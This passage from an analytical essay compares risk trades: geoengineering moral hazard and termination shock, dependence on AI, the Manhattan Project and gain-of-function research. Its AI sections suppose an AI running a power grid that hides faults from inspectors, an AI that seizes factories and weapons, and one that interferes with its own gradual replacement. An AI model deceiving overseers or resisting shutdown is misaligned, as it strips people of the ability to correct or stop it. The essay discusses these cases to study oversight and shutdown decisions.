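Four years before Clark's paper, Wagner and Zizzamia (2021) argued in *Green Moral Hazards* that dismissing geoengineering because of moral hazard is often unproductive. They thought the argument was too easy to adapt. People can use it against health insurance, seat belts or condoms, since each reduces the consequences of risky behaviour. Some economists use it against welfare payments, and environmentalists against technical fixes.

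Wagner and Merk add that seat-belt laws have reduced road deaths even though they may encourage riskier driving. They also recall that in the 1990s some environmentalists, including Al Gore, criticised calls to adapt to climate change as a distraction from cutting emissions. Gore later supported adaptation, and countries included it in the 2015 Paris Agreement.

The seat belt analogy reminds us to compare the protection with the extra risk, but aerosols differ in timing. Engineers have already tested the belt before a driver puts it on and might drive faster. With aerosols, society could take on more climate risk decades before anyone knew whether they would work, and later generations would bear the harm if they failed.

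Wagner and Zizzamia accept that geoengineering may displace mitigation. They suggest that its opponents use the public's unease about it to draw attention to climate change. People who find the technology unworkable, immoral or alarming might then demand faster emissions cuts, which Wagner and Zizzamia call an "inverse moral hazard". The experiments give little reason to expect this strategy to backfire or to achieve much.

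Research can also reduce false hopes. Issues in Science and Technology's *Research on Solar Climate Intervention Is the Best Defense Against Moral Hazard* gives the example of ocean iron fertilisation, adding iron to the sea so that plankton grow and absorb carbon. Critics feared that field research would create a moral hazard, but more than a dozen experiments cast doubt on whether the method worked, and policymakers turned to other ways of removing carbon. This is an argument for testing a rescue before anyone relies on it. It applies less well to AI, because each more capable model tends to raise hopes for the next.

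### Hopes for AI and climate policy

Hopes for AI could weaken climate policy in the same ways, but the public might react differently. People who fear aerosols have a reason to support emissions cuts, which would make aerosol use less likely, but hearing that AI will deliver cheap fusion power gives people no such reason. Carbon removal may be a closer comparison, because it deals with the cause of warming and so sounds more like a cure. Wagner and Merk cited a US survey in which people who had learned about carbon removal seemed slightly less willing to support emissions cuts.

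But believing in a remedy doesn't necessarily make people complacent. The Germans who thought aerosols would work bought no fewer offsets than those who didn't. A researcher could test the effect of hopes for AI directly by showing one group Hassabis's ten-year hopes for energy, another a balanced account and a third neither, then asking all three to vote on the same carbon tax.

Companies' climate pledges offer ambiguous evidence about whether the prospect of a technical rescue weakens other efforts, because a company can miss a target for different reasons. It may have weakened its pledge by dropping the target, postponing it or changing what counts towards it. Or it may have kept the target and continued to buy clean power, but demand for its services rose faster than it planned.

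In 2024 Google, which aimed for net-zero emissions by 2030, reported that its 2023 emissions were 48% above their 2019 level. Microsoft, which had promised to be removing more carbon than it emitted by 2030, reported a 29% rise since 2020. Data-centre expansion was a major reason for both increases. Both companies kept their 2030 targets, but Google had stopped claiming that its operations were already carbon neutral, which looks more like a weakened pledge.

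The companies had paying customers for their data centres and would have built them even if nobody expected AI to help the climate. That expectation could matter once a company falls behind on a climate target and its managers have to decide whether to build more slowly, pay more for clean power or carry on as before. Schmidt's remark about missing the climate goals is an argument for carrying on, but it does not show that any company did so for the reason he gave. Records of managers rejecting cleaner power because they expected AI to make up for it later would be much better evidence than a rise in emissions.

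Governments could do more damage by relaxing their efforts to cut emissions than technology companies could. If hopes for AI led countries to emit 1% more than they otherwise would, the extra 350 million tonnes a year would roughly equal what the IEA expects all data centres to emit in 2035.

Planners could also make the choice deliberately, as they do in the models Clark criticises. If they expect AI to halve the price of clean energy by 2040, the cheapest plan is to postpone some cuts until then. If the price falls by less, they can pay more than they planned for clean energy, but they cannot undo the warming that happened in the meantime.

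### Leaving AI safety to future AI

AI developers may worry less about the dangers of AI itself if they expect future systems to do the research that makes more powerful systems safe. Bostrom's proposed pause relies partly on help from AI with this research.

The expectation may be reasonable and still lead people to do too little now. In his example, AGI is five years away and the launch risk starts at 50%. Research that lowers the risk by 5% a year, followed by a sixteen-month pause, cuts it to about 20%. If researchers do nothing for those five years because they expect AI to do the work soon, the risk after a pause is about 26%. If a rival is close behind and the pause never happens, the risk at launch is about 39% with the earlier research and 50% without it. Waiting for AI to do the work therefore adds about six percentage points of risk if the pause happens and eleven if it doesn't.

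Relying on AI for safety research also raises a problem that aerosols do not. Before people can act on an AI's advice about safety, they need a way to tell whether it is honest and correct, and finding one is part of the research they hoped to hand over. Researchers could sensibly leave routine programming to next year's model, but they have much less reason to put off learning how to check its work.

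People can neglect the preparations for a rescue too. In July 2023 OpenAI announced a four-year project to build an AI that could do safety research, and promised the project a fifth of the computing power it had secured so far. The company disbanded the team in May 2024 after both of its leaders resigned. One of them, Jan Leike, said that the team had sometimes struggled to get computing power and that safety had taken second place to "shiny products". Commercial pressure explains this neglect better than complacency, but anyone who had done less safety work because they were counting on the project would have been left with neither the project nor the work they had skipped.

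### How much lost effort would cancel the benefit

A technology can be worth having even if it weakens other efforts, just as seat belts are worth having even if they make some people drive less carefully. Wagner and Merk concede that a fully rational climate policy would include less mitigation if geoengineering were available. Moral hazard makes a risk trade a bad one only if the lost effort would have prevented more harm than the technology does.

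People may relax before they know whether the technology works, so they bear the cost of the lost effort either way, whereas they get the benefit only if it succeeds. The trade therefore fails if

L > w·B

where

- L is the harm from the lost effort,
- B is the harm that the technology would prevent if it worked, and
- w is the chance that it works in time.

Any harm that the technology itself might do makes the trade worse still.

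In the model by Heutel and colleagues, the slower emissions cuts that come with relying on aerosols would add about 0.27°C of warming. If the aerosols could mask 1°C and every tenth of a degree did the same harm, slowing the cuts to rely on them would do more harm than good if their chance of working was below 27%. The true threshold is probably higher, because each extra tenth of a degree tends to do more damage in a hotter world.

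A much smaller loss of effort would defeat the climate case for hurrying AI, because the benefit of hurrying is much smaller. Having the new energy technology in 2050 instead of 2052 would avoid at most about 70 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide emissions, or 0.03°C of warming. That benefit would disappear if excitement about the faster timetable led countries to emit an extra 3 billion tonnes a year until 2050, about 9% of their current emissions from burning fuel. If AI had only an even chance of delivering the technology, an extra 4% would be enough to cancel the expected benefit. Only emissions caused by the hurry itself count towards these limits, since some people will expect AI to solve climate change however slowly it develops.

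## Could society stop relying on the technology?

If governments cut emissions less because they expect artificial cooling, they will need more of it, and for longer. They could correct that mistake later if they could safely stop the cooling. Stopping aerosol injection safely would be hard, because a sudden stop could do more harm than never having started.

### What happens when injection stops

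If aircraft stopped releasing particles into the stratosphere, 92% of those already there would remain after a month and about half after eight months, according to *The Risk of Termination Shock From Solar Geoengineering* (Parker and Irvine, 2018). As the particles fell out, more sunlight would reach the ground and the warming they had masked would start to return. The oceans heat up slowly, so even if all the particles vanished at once, only about a quarter of the eventual warming would arrive in the first year and half within ten years.

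If aerosol injection stopped, the climate would within one to two decades be close to what it would have been without injection, according to the Royal Society's *Solar radiation modification* (2025). A world that had never used aerosols would still be warming in response to its greenhouse gases. How fast temperatures rose after injection stopped would depend mainly on how much warming the particles had been masking. *Double Catastrophe* (Baum, Maher and Haqq-Misra, 2013) cites simulations in which the planet warms by about 2°C per decade, ten times the rate at the time.

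The eruption of Mount Pinatubo is a small natural precedent for stopping injection. Its particles briefly held back warming in the Arctic, and *Major volcanic eruptions episodically disrupted the continuity of polar warming* describes how quickly the warming resumed once the particles cleared. But one eruption offsets much less warming than decades of injection would.

The planet would end up about as hot as if nobody had ever used aerosols, so the additional harm would come from the speed of the warming. As the climate warms, the places with a given temperature move towards the poles or uphill, and plants and animals have to follow them, adapt or die out locally. *Speed of environmental change frames relative ecological risk* (Hueholt, Barnes and colleagues, 2024) reports that land species can move at less than about 2 kilometres a year on average, and marine species at about 7.

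SRM360's *What Is Termination Shock?* describes a simulation in which aerosol injection ran for fifty years and stopped suddenly in 2070. The halt would force species to move almost three times as fast as under moderate warming. Temperature zones on land moved at about 10 kilometres a year, faster than most mammals can spread, and trees and amphibians would do worse.

Cooling the planet too quickly at the start can cause similar damage. Hueholt and colleagues compared an aerosol programme that began in 2035 and held temperatures steady with one that began in 2045 and cooled the planet quickly to make up for the delay. The steady programme kept temperature zones on land moving about as slowly as before the industrial era. In the 20 years after the delayed start, zones moved faster than 2 kilometres a year across 66% of the land, compared with 61% without aerosols. Waiting for an emergency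 and then cooling quickly could therefore strain ecosystems more, at first, than the warming itself.

A small programme could stop overnight without much danger. Parker and Irvine treat an extra 0.2°C of warming per decade as the most that people should accept. About half the warming that a programme hides returns within a decade of stopping, so one hiding up to 0.4°C would stay within that limit. A larger one would have to wind down over fifty years for each degree it hides. In the economic model that Clark examined, slower emissions cuts lead to 0.27°C of extra warming, which would add more than 13 years to the wind-down.

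### A war followed by rapid warming

People who depended on the cooling would have strong reasons to keep it going. Baum thought that in normal times only incompetent or malicious people would stop it. He and his co-authors therefore asked what could halt injection even if everyone wanted it to continue.

In their scenario, countries use aerosols to hold the temperature steady while they go on emitting greenhouse gases. A pandemic or nuclear war then kills much of the world's population and leaves the survivors unable to keep injecting aerosols. Trade between regions stops. The best-placed survivors live in farming communities far from the disaster and already know how to feed themselves. When their fuel and fertiliser run out, they have to work the land by hand and harvests shrink, but people have lived that way for most of history.

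Then the hidden warming returns. A few very hot days while crops are flowering can ruin a harvest, though communities could store food from good years to survive the bad ones. A bigger problem is that the climate would be different every few years. Farmers might not know what to plant, because the scientists who could have told them would be gone, and they might not have the right seeds anyway. Baum and colleagues could not rule out human extinction, but they also thought the survivors might adapt and rebuild.

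After a nuclear war, smoke from burning cities would block sunlight. Temperatures could plunge at first and then rise rapidly as both the smoke and the aerosols cleared.

The proper comparison is with the same war in a world that had never used aerosols. That world would already be hotter when the war began, and its farmers might be poorer and hungrier. Baum and colleagues acknowledge that a society protected by aerosols might be stronger and so better able to survive the first disaster. They still expect the double catastrophe to be worse, because survivors would face in a decade or two the warming that people in the other world had much longer to adapt to. They conclude that the decision to use aerosols depends on whether this scenario is more likely to destroy civilisation than climate change alone.

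### Whether spare aircraft would be enough

Parker and Irvine think most writers have exaggerated the danger by asking how bad termination shock would be without asking how it could happen. It would happen only if the particles were offsetting a lot of warming, injection stopped suddenly, and nobody could restart it for many months.

The delay before the warming returns gives people time to act. SRM360 cites a study in which a one-year interruption reduced the cooling by about 20%, and the cooling then recovered quickly. To stop the flights, a terrorist attack would have to disable hundreds of aircraft at many airfields, and any country with spare aircraft could then take over. Parker and Irvine compare this backup capacity to satellite navigation, where Europe, China and Russia built their own systems although they could already use the American one.

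They also calculated how poor the world would have to become to be unable to afford injection. They assumed a new fleet would cost $50 billion, more than the highest estimates for the first year. That would reach 1% of the combined output of the twenty largest economies only if their output fell by more than 90%. Either the United States or China could pay for it alone even after losing 70% of its output. By comparison, the Second World War reduced Europe's output by 21%, and the First World War and the 1918 flu together reduced it by 13%.

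This argument is a strong answer to the fear that a terrorist attack, a recession or a regional war would cause termination shock. Baum and colleagues largely agree, as they thought neither world war would have stopped a programme that many countries could run. But after a nuclear war, a government that could afford aircraft might have no working factory, refinery or air traffic control. Spare aircraft would help only if crews, fuel and particles had survived too.

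Tang and Kemp (2024), in *A Fate Worse Than Warming?*, add that a solar storm as large as the one in 1859 could affect every country's backups at once. It could damage electronics and power grids around the world for months, grounding many of the spare aircraft along with the ones they were meant to replace. Estimates of the chance of such a storm in roughly the next decade run from 0.46% to 20.3%, too wide a range for either end to be reliable.

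They also doubt that governments would act sensibly just because it was cheap to do so. During the COVID-19 pandemic, an extra three billion vaccine doses would have cost at most $120 billion and brought benefits of $17.4 trillion, yet production stayed far too low. This is an imperfect comparison, because much of the benefit of those doses would have gone to other countries, whereas a single government could restart injection in its own interest and protect everyone else too. The example is better evidence that governments would fail to buy spare aircraft beforehand, when the danger seemed remote. Parker and Irvine accept that societies sometimes skip obvious precautions, as they did before Hurricane Katrina and the Fukushima nuclear accident.

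They also concede that no backup would survive a true global catastrophe, but they argue that aerosols are not unusual in this respect because modern farming and health care would fail too. That is true, but people already depend on farming and health care. Society can still decide whether to add another system whose failure would make a global catastrophe worse.

### Decades without a serious failure

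Tang and Kemp argue that governance of aerosol injection would have to be "near perfect for multiple decades" to avoid the worst dangers. Governments would have to agree on how much to cool, keep monitoring the results, maintain backups that could withstand a solar storm, and cut emissions so that the programme could eventually end. They would have to keep this up through elections, wars and changes of alliance. The Royal Society adds that nobody would know at the start how long the commitment would last, and that it could last for centuries.

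Small yearly risks add up to a large one over a long commitment. Estrada, Bastien-Olvera and colleagues (2026) calculate in *Economic assessment of SRM under socio-political and geophysical tipping dynamics* that a 1% yearly chance of permanent failure amounts to about 64% over a century, and even a 0.1% yearly chance amounts to 10%. In the survival formula, r stands for this kind of lasting yearly risk.

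They then estimated when injection would do more economic good than harm. If countries made no effort to cut emissions, it was worthwhile only if the yearly chance of failure was below about 0.5%. That limit rose to 4.5% if people could spread the return of the hidden warming over 20 years after a failure. If countries started cutting emissions seriously in 2030, injection was worthwhile in most cases, except when the warming returned in less than five years.

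Surprisingly, they found that with no emissions cuts, a yearly failure risk of about 3% led to more damage than one of 10%. A very unreliable programme tends to fail early, when it is offsetting little warming, while a fairly reliable one lasts long enough for people to become dependent on it.

The exact limits deserve little weight. Estrada and colleagues had to guess how fast warming must be to trigger a catastrophe, and they call their numbers illustrative. They also assume every failure is permanent, whereas Parker and Irvine mainly argue that people could repair most failures within months. A 1% yearly chance of an interruption might mean a far smaller chance of a permanent halt.

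Tang and Kemp also make a broader point, similar to Clark's, that is harder to answer. Governments that had failed to cooperate on emissions would have to cooperate even better on aerosol injection. Tang and Kemp therefore favour using aerosols to hide only a little warming, and combining them with methods that would not fail for the same reasons. Trees, for example, would keep absorbing carbon dioxide after a solar storm that stopped injection.

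### What would survive an AI shutdown

People might have to switch off AI because of a war, a cyberattack or evidence that it was dangerous. How much they lost would depend on whether AI had given them knowledge or was running something for them.

Knowledge gained from AI would survive a shutdown of the technology. If every AI system stopped tomorrow, the Chinese storage stations that use vitamin C in their batteries could continue to do so, because the recipe is simple and the engineers understand it. Researchers would still have the protein shapes that AlphaFold has predicted. A new vaccine or solar panel would also keep working.

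Society could stop relying on AI only if people could use the knowledge it produced without its help. Suppose AI designed a power station so complicated that no engineer could diagnose its faults. If the AI were shut down, the station would run only until something broke. A fusion reactor designed by AI could also keep running after the AI was shut down, but not if it needed AI software to adjust its magnets many times a second. Advocates of AI-designed energy technology should therefore say who would run and repair it without AI.

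Services that need AI to keep running are the closest parallel to aerosol injection. If AI balanced a country's power grid, a shutdown would end the benefit and might leave people worse off than if they had never relied on it. They would also have much less time to respond than if injection stopped. SRM360 points out that people feel a grid failure almost immediately, whereas they would have months to restart injection.

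Recent infrastructure failures show how little warning there can be. On 28 April 2025 Spain and Portugal lost power within seconds. A failure of AI that controlled a grid could be just as sudden, though AI did not cause this blackout. Operators restored most of the supply by the next morning, partly with electricity from France and Morocco, the kind of help from neighbours that Parker and Irvine have in mind. That October a fault at Amazon's data centres in Virginia disrupted banks, messaging apps and the AI search service Perplexity for much of a day. Many of these companies were competitors, but all depended on Amazon.

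Having several AI companies is a weaker safeguard than it seems. If they rent the same data centres or buy the same chips, one failure can stop them all. They may also train their models in similar ways, so a dangerous flaw in one would be a reason to suspect the others. Data centres would also be obvious targets in a war, and losing them could interrupt power and food deliveries just as people needed them most, a smaller version of the double catastrophe.

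With aerosols, the danger grows because greenhouse gases build up while the particles hide their effect. The nearest equivalent with AI is the gradual loss of human skill, which people may not notice while the system is working. Some early evidence of this comes from medicine. In 2025 Budzyń and colleagues studied doctors at four Polish clinics that had introduced AI to help find growths in the bowel that can turn into cancer. The doctors found such growths in 28.4% of examinations before the clinics introduced AI, and in 22.4% of the examinations they did without it afterwards.

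The study did not randomly assign doctors to use AI, so differences between patients or heavier workloads could explain part of the fall. It also covers only one skill over a few months. But if the effect is real, a hospital that lost its AI would do worse than it did before adopting it.

Dependence on AI services is probably easier to undo than dependence on aerosols, as long as somebody pays to maintain the old skills. A hospital can require doctors to do some examinations unaided, and a grid company can make its staff run the network by hand several times a year. Losing AI services would have more sudden effects than losing aerosols, but a country could retrain its grid operators within a few years, whereas carbon dioxide stays in the atmosphere for centuries.

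The two kinds of dependence could also combine. Tang and Kemp suggest that governments might use AI to manage injection, because injection would require constant adjustments based on huge amounts of data. If people then had to switch off the AI, they would have a few months to learn to run the cooling without it.

### When nobody can switch the AI off

Losing control of AI is a different danger. Termination shock happens when a useful system stops, and the remedy is to restart it. If an AI were acting against people's interests and they could not shut it down, the harm would come from the system continuing to run, so spare data centres would not help. A second AI might help if people could trust it and it could defeat the first, but those conditions are much harder to meet than getting a spare aircraft to fly.

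Such a loss could also be permanent. A society that suffered termination shock could eventually adapt to the hotter climate, and survivors might even resume injection. But if an AI took control of factories, weapons and communications, people might never regain it. Maintenance could not repair this, so all the protection has to come beforehand.

Control could also slip away without any dramatic takeover, if a government came to depend on a system so heavily that it would not switch it off. Suppose officials suspect that the AI running their power grid has been hiding faults from its inspectors. They can keep using it, or they can shut it down and accept blackouts. If p is the chance that the system is dangerous, H the harm it would do if it were, and C the cost of shutting it down, they should shut it down when

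p > C/H

Early on, trained staff can take over from the system, so a shutdown might cost $5 billion. If a dangerous system would do $500 billion of harm, officials can justify switching it off when they see a 1% chance that it is dangerous. Ten years later, most of the staff have retired and a shutdown would cost $100 billion, so the chance must be 20%. Evidence that would once have persuaded officials to shut the system down no longer does, although the system is no safer.

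A more capable system could also do more harm, which would lower the threshold again. But blackouts are immediate and voters will blame whoever caused them, while the danger from the AI is uncertain and may be left to the next government. Officials are therefore likely to wait for stronger proof than the formula requires.

Parker and Irvine describe a similar problem with aerosols. If many countries can run the system, no country can end it alone. This makes a sudden halt less likely, but people harmed by the cooling might be unable to stop it, even if they were a majority. Similarly, a government that switched off an AI it distrusted might fear falling behind rivals that kept using theirs.

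They expect that most opponents of aerosols would want their use to end gradually rather than suddenly. They compare these opponents to people living near a nuclear power station they never wanted, who would ask for it to close safely, not for a meltdown. A gradual end works for aerosols because sulphur particles behave the same way whether or not anyone plans to stop using them. A dangerous AI might behave differently if it could recognise that people were replacing it, and a ten-year wind-down might give it ten years to interfere. A gradual withdrawal from AI is therefore safest while people still trust the system, or when they can cut it off at once if they stop trusting it.

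### Benefits that last and gradual withdrawal

Trading one risk for another is safer when the benefits outlast the technology and people can stop using it gradually. The table applies this test to five cases, using Parker and Irvine's rule of fifty years for each degree of cooling.

| Technology | What people keep if it stops | How soon a halt does harm | Gradual withdrawal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Battery recipe found by AI | The recipe and the batteries | It does none | Unnecessary |
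| Aerosols hiding 0.3°C | The damage they avoided while cooling lasted | Slowly, over years | About 15 years, if people want it |
| Aerosols hiding 2°C | The same, but the warming returns fast | After several months | About 100 years |
| AI control of a power grid | The grid, if staff can still run it | Within seconds or minutes | Possible while trained staff remain |
| AI beyond human control | Nothing they can count on | Harm comes from its continuing | Impossible |

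A long wind-down leaves time for something else to go wrong. Tang and Kemp cite a model that puts the chance of an accidental nuclear war between the United States and Russia at 0.9% a year. At that rate, the chance is about 13% over 15 years and 60% over a century. Such a war would be terrible in any case, but it would also lead to termination shock if the aerosols were still masking a lot of warming. The cooling would shrink as the wind-down went on, so a war near the end would be less dangerous than one near the beginning.

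The test also separates claims that AI leaders tend to make together. People could keep using the better batteries and new superconductors that Hassabis hopes for even if AI were shut down. The same is true of a single treatment that stopped ageing, if AI found one. But if AI had to redesign the treatment for each patient every year, a shutdown could bring ageing back for everyone who depended on it. Bostrom's estimate of 1,400 years of expected life assumes that the death rate stays low, so it should be reduced if keeping the rate low requires AI that people may one day have to switch off.

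The test is whether people can keep the benefits of a trade after they stop relying on the technology that produced them. A technology that passes is not necessarily safe, because dangerous knowledge lasts just as useful knowledge does. For example, nobody can withdraw the plans for a deadly virus once they have spread.

This condition is also easiest to meet at the beginning. A government could limit aerosol cooling to a few tenths of a degree, which it could safely stop, and exceed that only when emissions were falling quickly. It could let AI recommend how to run the grid while trained staff made the decisions, and regularly switch the AI off to check that the staff could still manage without it. Both precautions give up some of the benefit, and a government adopting the technology in a hurry would be tempted to postpone them.

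## Do hurried projects stop when the threat that justified them passes?

A government that hurries a technology to meet an emergency may find it hard to stop when the emergency ends. The best-known case is the Manhattan Project, the American-led programme that built the first atomic bombs. Months before they had a bomb to test, its scientists learned that the threat they had feared most did not exist.

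### How the atomic bomb outlived its first purpose

Many scientists backed the Manhattan Project because they feared that Germany would build an atomic bomb first. They traded one risk for another, helping to create a terrible weapon so that Hitler would not be the only one to have it. Their fear was reasonable. German chemists had discovered nuclear fission, and according to HistoryNet, German uranium research began two years before the American work. When Allied raids damaged a Norwegian plant that made heavy water, an ingredient for reactors, the Germans quickly rebuilt it.

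The Germans had decided by the end of 1942 that a bomb project was unlikely to succeed, according to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *The Race for the Bomb*. The Allies did not know this, so they sent an intelligence unit, the Alsos Mission, to find out. In November 1944, eight months before the first American test, its scientific head, Samuel Goudsmit, concluded that the Germans had not built a bomb and probably would not build one soon.

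The work continued with a new purpose. The museum quotes the historian Alex Wellerstein, who describes a gradual shift from building a deterrent against Germany to building a weapon for first use against Japan. Because the shift was gradual, there was no single day when the project's leaders had to justify the project again.

### Why Rotblat left and others stayed

In *Rotblat Account*, the Polish-born physicist Joseph Rotblat recalls a dinner in March 1944 at which General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, said its real purpose was to subdue the Soviets. Rotblat was shocked, because the Soviet Union was an ally and thousands of its soldiers were dying every day fighting Germany. He already doubted that Germany could finish a bomb before the war ended, but he kept working because he could not rule out the Germans finding a shortcut. *Joseph Rotblat* (Underwood, 2009) quotes the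 passage in which he explains this.

When Joseph Rotblat learned in late 1944 that Germany had abandoned its bomb project, he asked to leave the Manhattan Project, and he sailed for Britain on Christmas Eve. Holdren, in *Retrospective*, calls him the only scientist to leave on moral grounds once it was clear that Germany would fail to build a bomb.

Rotblat asked why others had not done the same. The reason he heard most often was curiosity about whether their calculations were right. These scientists thought the debate about using the bomb could wait until after the test. Others believed the bomb would save American lives by ending the war with Japan, and planned to oppose its further use once peace came. Some agreed that the project should have stopped but feared for their careers. He thought most scientists had no moral scruples about the work and were content to let others decide how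 to use it.

These are one man's memories, forty years later, of colleagues who had made the opposite choice. But Richard Feynman, who stayed, said much the same about himself. In 1981 he said it never occurred to him to reconsider why he was continuing when Germany was defeated, and he called this immoral. In another recollection, which Quotewise reproduces, he said he and his colleagues had started for a good reason, then enjoyed the hard work, "and you stop thinking".

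Rotblat's departure could not prompt his colleagues to reconsider their work. Security officers had compiled a file accusing him of planning to parachute into Soviet-held Poland with the bomb's secrets. He easily showed that much of it was invented. The intelligence chief conceded that the file was worthless but still forbade him to discuss his reasons for leaving. The official explanation was that he was worried about his wife in Poland, so a colleague who shared his doubts would not have known that anyone had acted on them.

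### What the Manhattan Project proves

The case does not show that the scientists were wrong to begin. They could not have known in 1942 that Germany would give up, and a Nazi monopoly on atomic weapons would have been a catastrophe. It also does not show that only habit kept them going. The war with Japan was still killing people, so scientists who had joined to shorten the war still had a reason to continue.

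Edward Teller, who later helped create the hydrogen bomb, gave another justification. In an interview with the Academy of Achievement, he said the project had ensured that the United States entered the atomic age before the Soviet Union, where the physicist Igor Kurchatov had already made great progress. But Teller also said that the Americans' success had made it clear that a bomb was possible, and that the Soviets caught up only four years later. The American project, which began as a race against Germany, had therefore encouraged the Soviet one.

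The new reasons may have been good, but they called for a new comparison. The original choice had been between an American bomb and a German one. Japan was nowhere near having a bomb, so the choice was now between using a new weapon and continuing the war by other means, and either would affect relations with the Soviet Union. The case shows that a project can lose its original justification without anyone in charge having to defend the new one.

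### Whether the test could ignite the atmosphere

Some of the physicists had also considered a much larger danger, which Baum used as a precedent for his great downside dilemma. At a meeting in Berkeley in 1942, Teller asked whether an atomic explosion could heat the air enough to make nitrogen nuclei fuse. Each fusion would release energy, and if that energy heated enough of the surrounding air to cause more fusion, the reaction might spread through the whole atmosphere.

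J. Robert Oppenheimer, who would soon lead the laboratory at Los Alamos, travelled to Michigan to consult Arthur Compton, the head of the project's Chicago laboratory. According to his memoir, quoted by Kuznick, Compton concluded that if ignition was possible, "these bombs must never be made."

The physicist Hans Bethe meanwhile worked out how likely the reaction was. In a 1991 interview printed in Horgan's *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth*, Bethe said he had found it "just incredibly unlikely". He said that by the Trinity test on 16 July 1945, he was completely certain it would not happen.

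Very hot air radiates energy away, so the reaction can spread only if fusion supplies energy faster than radiation removes it. Teller and his colleagues Emil Konopinski and Cloyd Marvin reported that the losses would always exceed the gains, but they also called for further work. Baum and Häggström both treat that call as a doubt the physicists had before the test, but the report dates from August 1946, more than a year after it.

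Before the test, the physicists had only theory and estimates to go on because, as Wiescher and Langanke (2024) explain in *Manhattan Project astrophysics*, nobody had measured how readily nitrogen nuclei fuse. In the early 1950s, years after the explosion, scientists at Oak Ridge National Laboratory built an accelerator to find out. Their measurements confirmed that Bethe was right and showed that fusion was even less likely than the 1946 report had assumed.

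### Compton's three in a million

The novelist Pearl Buck told a famous story about Compton in a 1959 magazine article. She wrote that he would have stopped the project if the chance of destroying the world had been more than about three in a million, and that the calculated chance was slightly lower. Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon* quotes her article and Bethe's later reply: "Ignition is not a matter of probabilities; it is simply impossible." Bethe thought Buck had completely misunderstood Compton.

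Kent (2002), in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, could not see how any meaningful calculation would have produced such a number. He still thought Compton had probably said it, because as far as he knew Compton never corrected the article. Bethe suggested to Kent, through an intermediary, that Compton had made up the figure "off the top of his head".

If Compton did set that limit, it was loose. About 2.3 billion people were alive in 1945, so a risk of three in a million amounted to about 7,000 expected deaths, not counting later generations. Kent calculated that, to be consistent with official policy on radiation hazards, the risk of global catastrophe would have to be no higher than about one in a million billion per year.

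The limit should also have become stricter as the war went on. Compton told Buck that it would be better to accept "the slavery of the Nazis" than to risk ending humanity, so he was weighing the danger against a Nazi victory. By July 1945 Germany had surrendered. A risk that might have been worth taking to stop Hitler was harder to justify when the remaining enemy was Japan, which was already close to defeat.

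### Making viruses spread more easily to prepare for a pandemic

Research on dangerous viruses provides a peacetime test of this question. In 2011 two teams, led by Ron Fouchier in the Netherlands and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in the United States, altered H5N1 bird flu so that it could spread through the air between ferrets, which catch and transmit flu much as people do. The natural virus rarely infected people, but it had killed more than half of those with confirmed infections. The researchers accepted a small risk of starting a pandemic to prepare for a natural one.

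They argued that the experiments would help health officials recognise dangerous changes in wild viruses and choose which vaccines to prepare. The experiments had also shown that H5N1 could gain the ability to spread between mammals, which some experts had doubted. Critics answered that surveillance of wild birds and farms was too patchy for the results to be much use. A mutation that matters in one strain may do little in another, and researchers could learn a good deal from safer experiments.

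The two sides' estimates of the danger differed greatly. In *Moratorium on Research Intended To Create Novel Potential Pandemic Pathogens* (2014), Marc Lipsitch and Thomas Inglesby used past infections in high-security laboratories to estimate about a 0.2% chance of an infection per laboratory per year. They thought an infected worker had a 5–60% chance of starting widespread transmission, which implied a 0.01–0.1% chance of a pandemic for each year that a laboratory did such work. Because a flu pandemic could kill so many people, that amounted to between 2,000 and 1.4 million expected deaths per laboratory-year.

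Fouchier replied in 2015 that an average accident rate did not apply to his laboratory, which had extra equipment, vaccinated staff and antiviral drugs. He calculated that an accidental infection there would happen less than once in 33 billion years. The extra precautions surely reduced the risk, but the chance that one of his assumptions was wrong must be far higher than the risk he calculated. For example, protective clothing does little good if people do not know which virus they are handling. In 2014, workers at the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention accidentally contaminated a milder flu sample with H5N1 and sent it to another laboratory.

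Unlike the bomb project, this research stopped more than once. Flu scientists announced a 60-day voluntary pause in January 2012 and extended it to about a year. In October 2014, after several accidents at federal laboratories, the US government paused funding for experiments that might make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous. It lifted the pause in December 2017 and introduced a review process, under which officials later allowed work in Fouchier's and Kawaoka's laboratories to resume.

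In May 2025 President Trump ordered a new halt to federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research", meaning experiments that could make a pathogen deadlier or more transmissible. He gave officials 120 days to replace the existing oversight policy, but they missed the September deadline. Meanwhile, the National Institutes of Health, which funds most US medical research, suspended dozens of projects.

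This history shows that an outside funder can interrupt a risky programme even when the people running it want to continue. But another flu pandemic is always possible, so the threat that justifies the research never goes away, and no discovery like Goudsmit's could remove the researchers' reason for continuing. Critics have to argue that the experiments no longer reduce the danger enough to justify the risk, which is much harder to settle than whether Germany had a bomb.

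### Institutional momentum

Gardiner calls the tendency to finish big projects once they have started "institutional momentum" and gives two causes. People want to justify what they have already spent (sunk costs), and starting a project usually creates organisations whose job is to promote it. The best time to stop a project may therefore be before anyone has spent the money or founded the organisations.

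The Manhattan Project's leaders were under pressure to justify its cost. In March 1945 James Byrnes, who directed the American war economy, warned President Roosevelt that spending was approaching $2 billion with no assurance of success, and that if the project failed it would face "relentless investigation and criticism". That gave officials a strong reason to produce a working bomb, whatever Germany was doing.

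A defender can argue that finishing is often sensible because, once a project has spent nine-tenths of its budget, the last tenth buys the whole result, so a weaker reason may justify the remaining cost. This reasoning works for a bridge, but with a dangerous technology, most of the danger may come at the end. By late 1944, the Americans had paid for most of the bomb but had not yet used it or started an arms race with it.

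Official approval can also outlast the argument for it. Kent describes how physicists assessed whether a new particle collider at Brookhaven National Laboratory might destroy the Earth. In the first version of their paper, they derived an upper limit on the risk of one in 5,000 and called it part of "a comfortable margin of error". They withdrew that claim after Kent criticised it, and relied instead on theoretical arguments that the disaster could not happen. Kent accepted that those arguments might well be right, but he understood that the US government had approved the experiments because of the original paper, and he knew of no attempt to seek approval again.

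Some projects can still be stopped despite Gardiner's mechanism, as the pauses in virus research show. The mechanism is strongest when the people who decide whether to continue would lose money, status or their jobs by stopping.

### The claim that careful developers must get there first

Some AI developers justify speed by pointing to their rivals, as the atomic scientists did. Dario Amodei of Anthropic makes this case in *The Adolescence of Technology*, the essay that Häggström criticised. Amodei published it in January 2026 (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei’s 20,000-word essay on how AI ‘will test’ humanity*).

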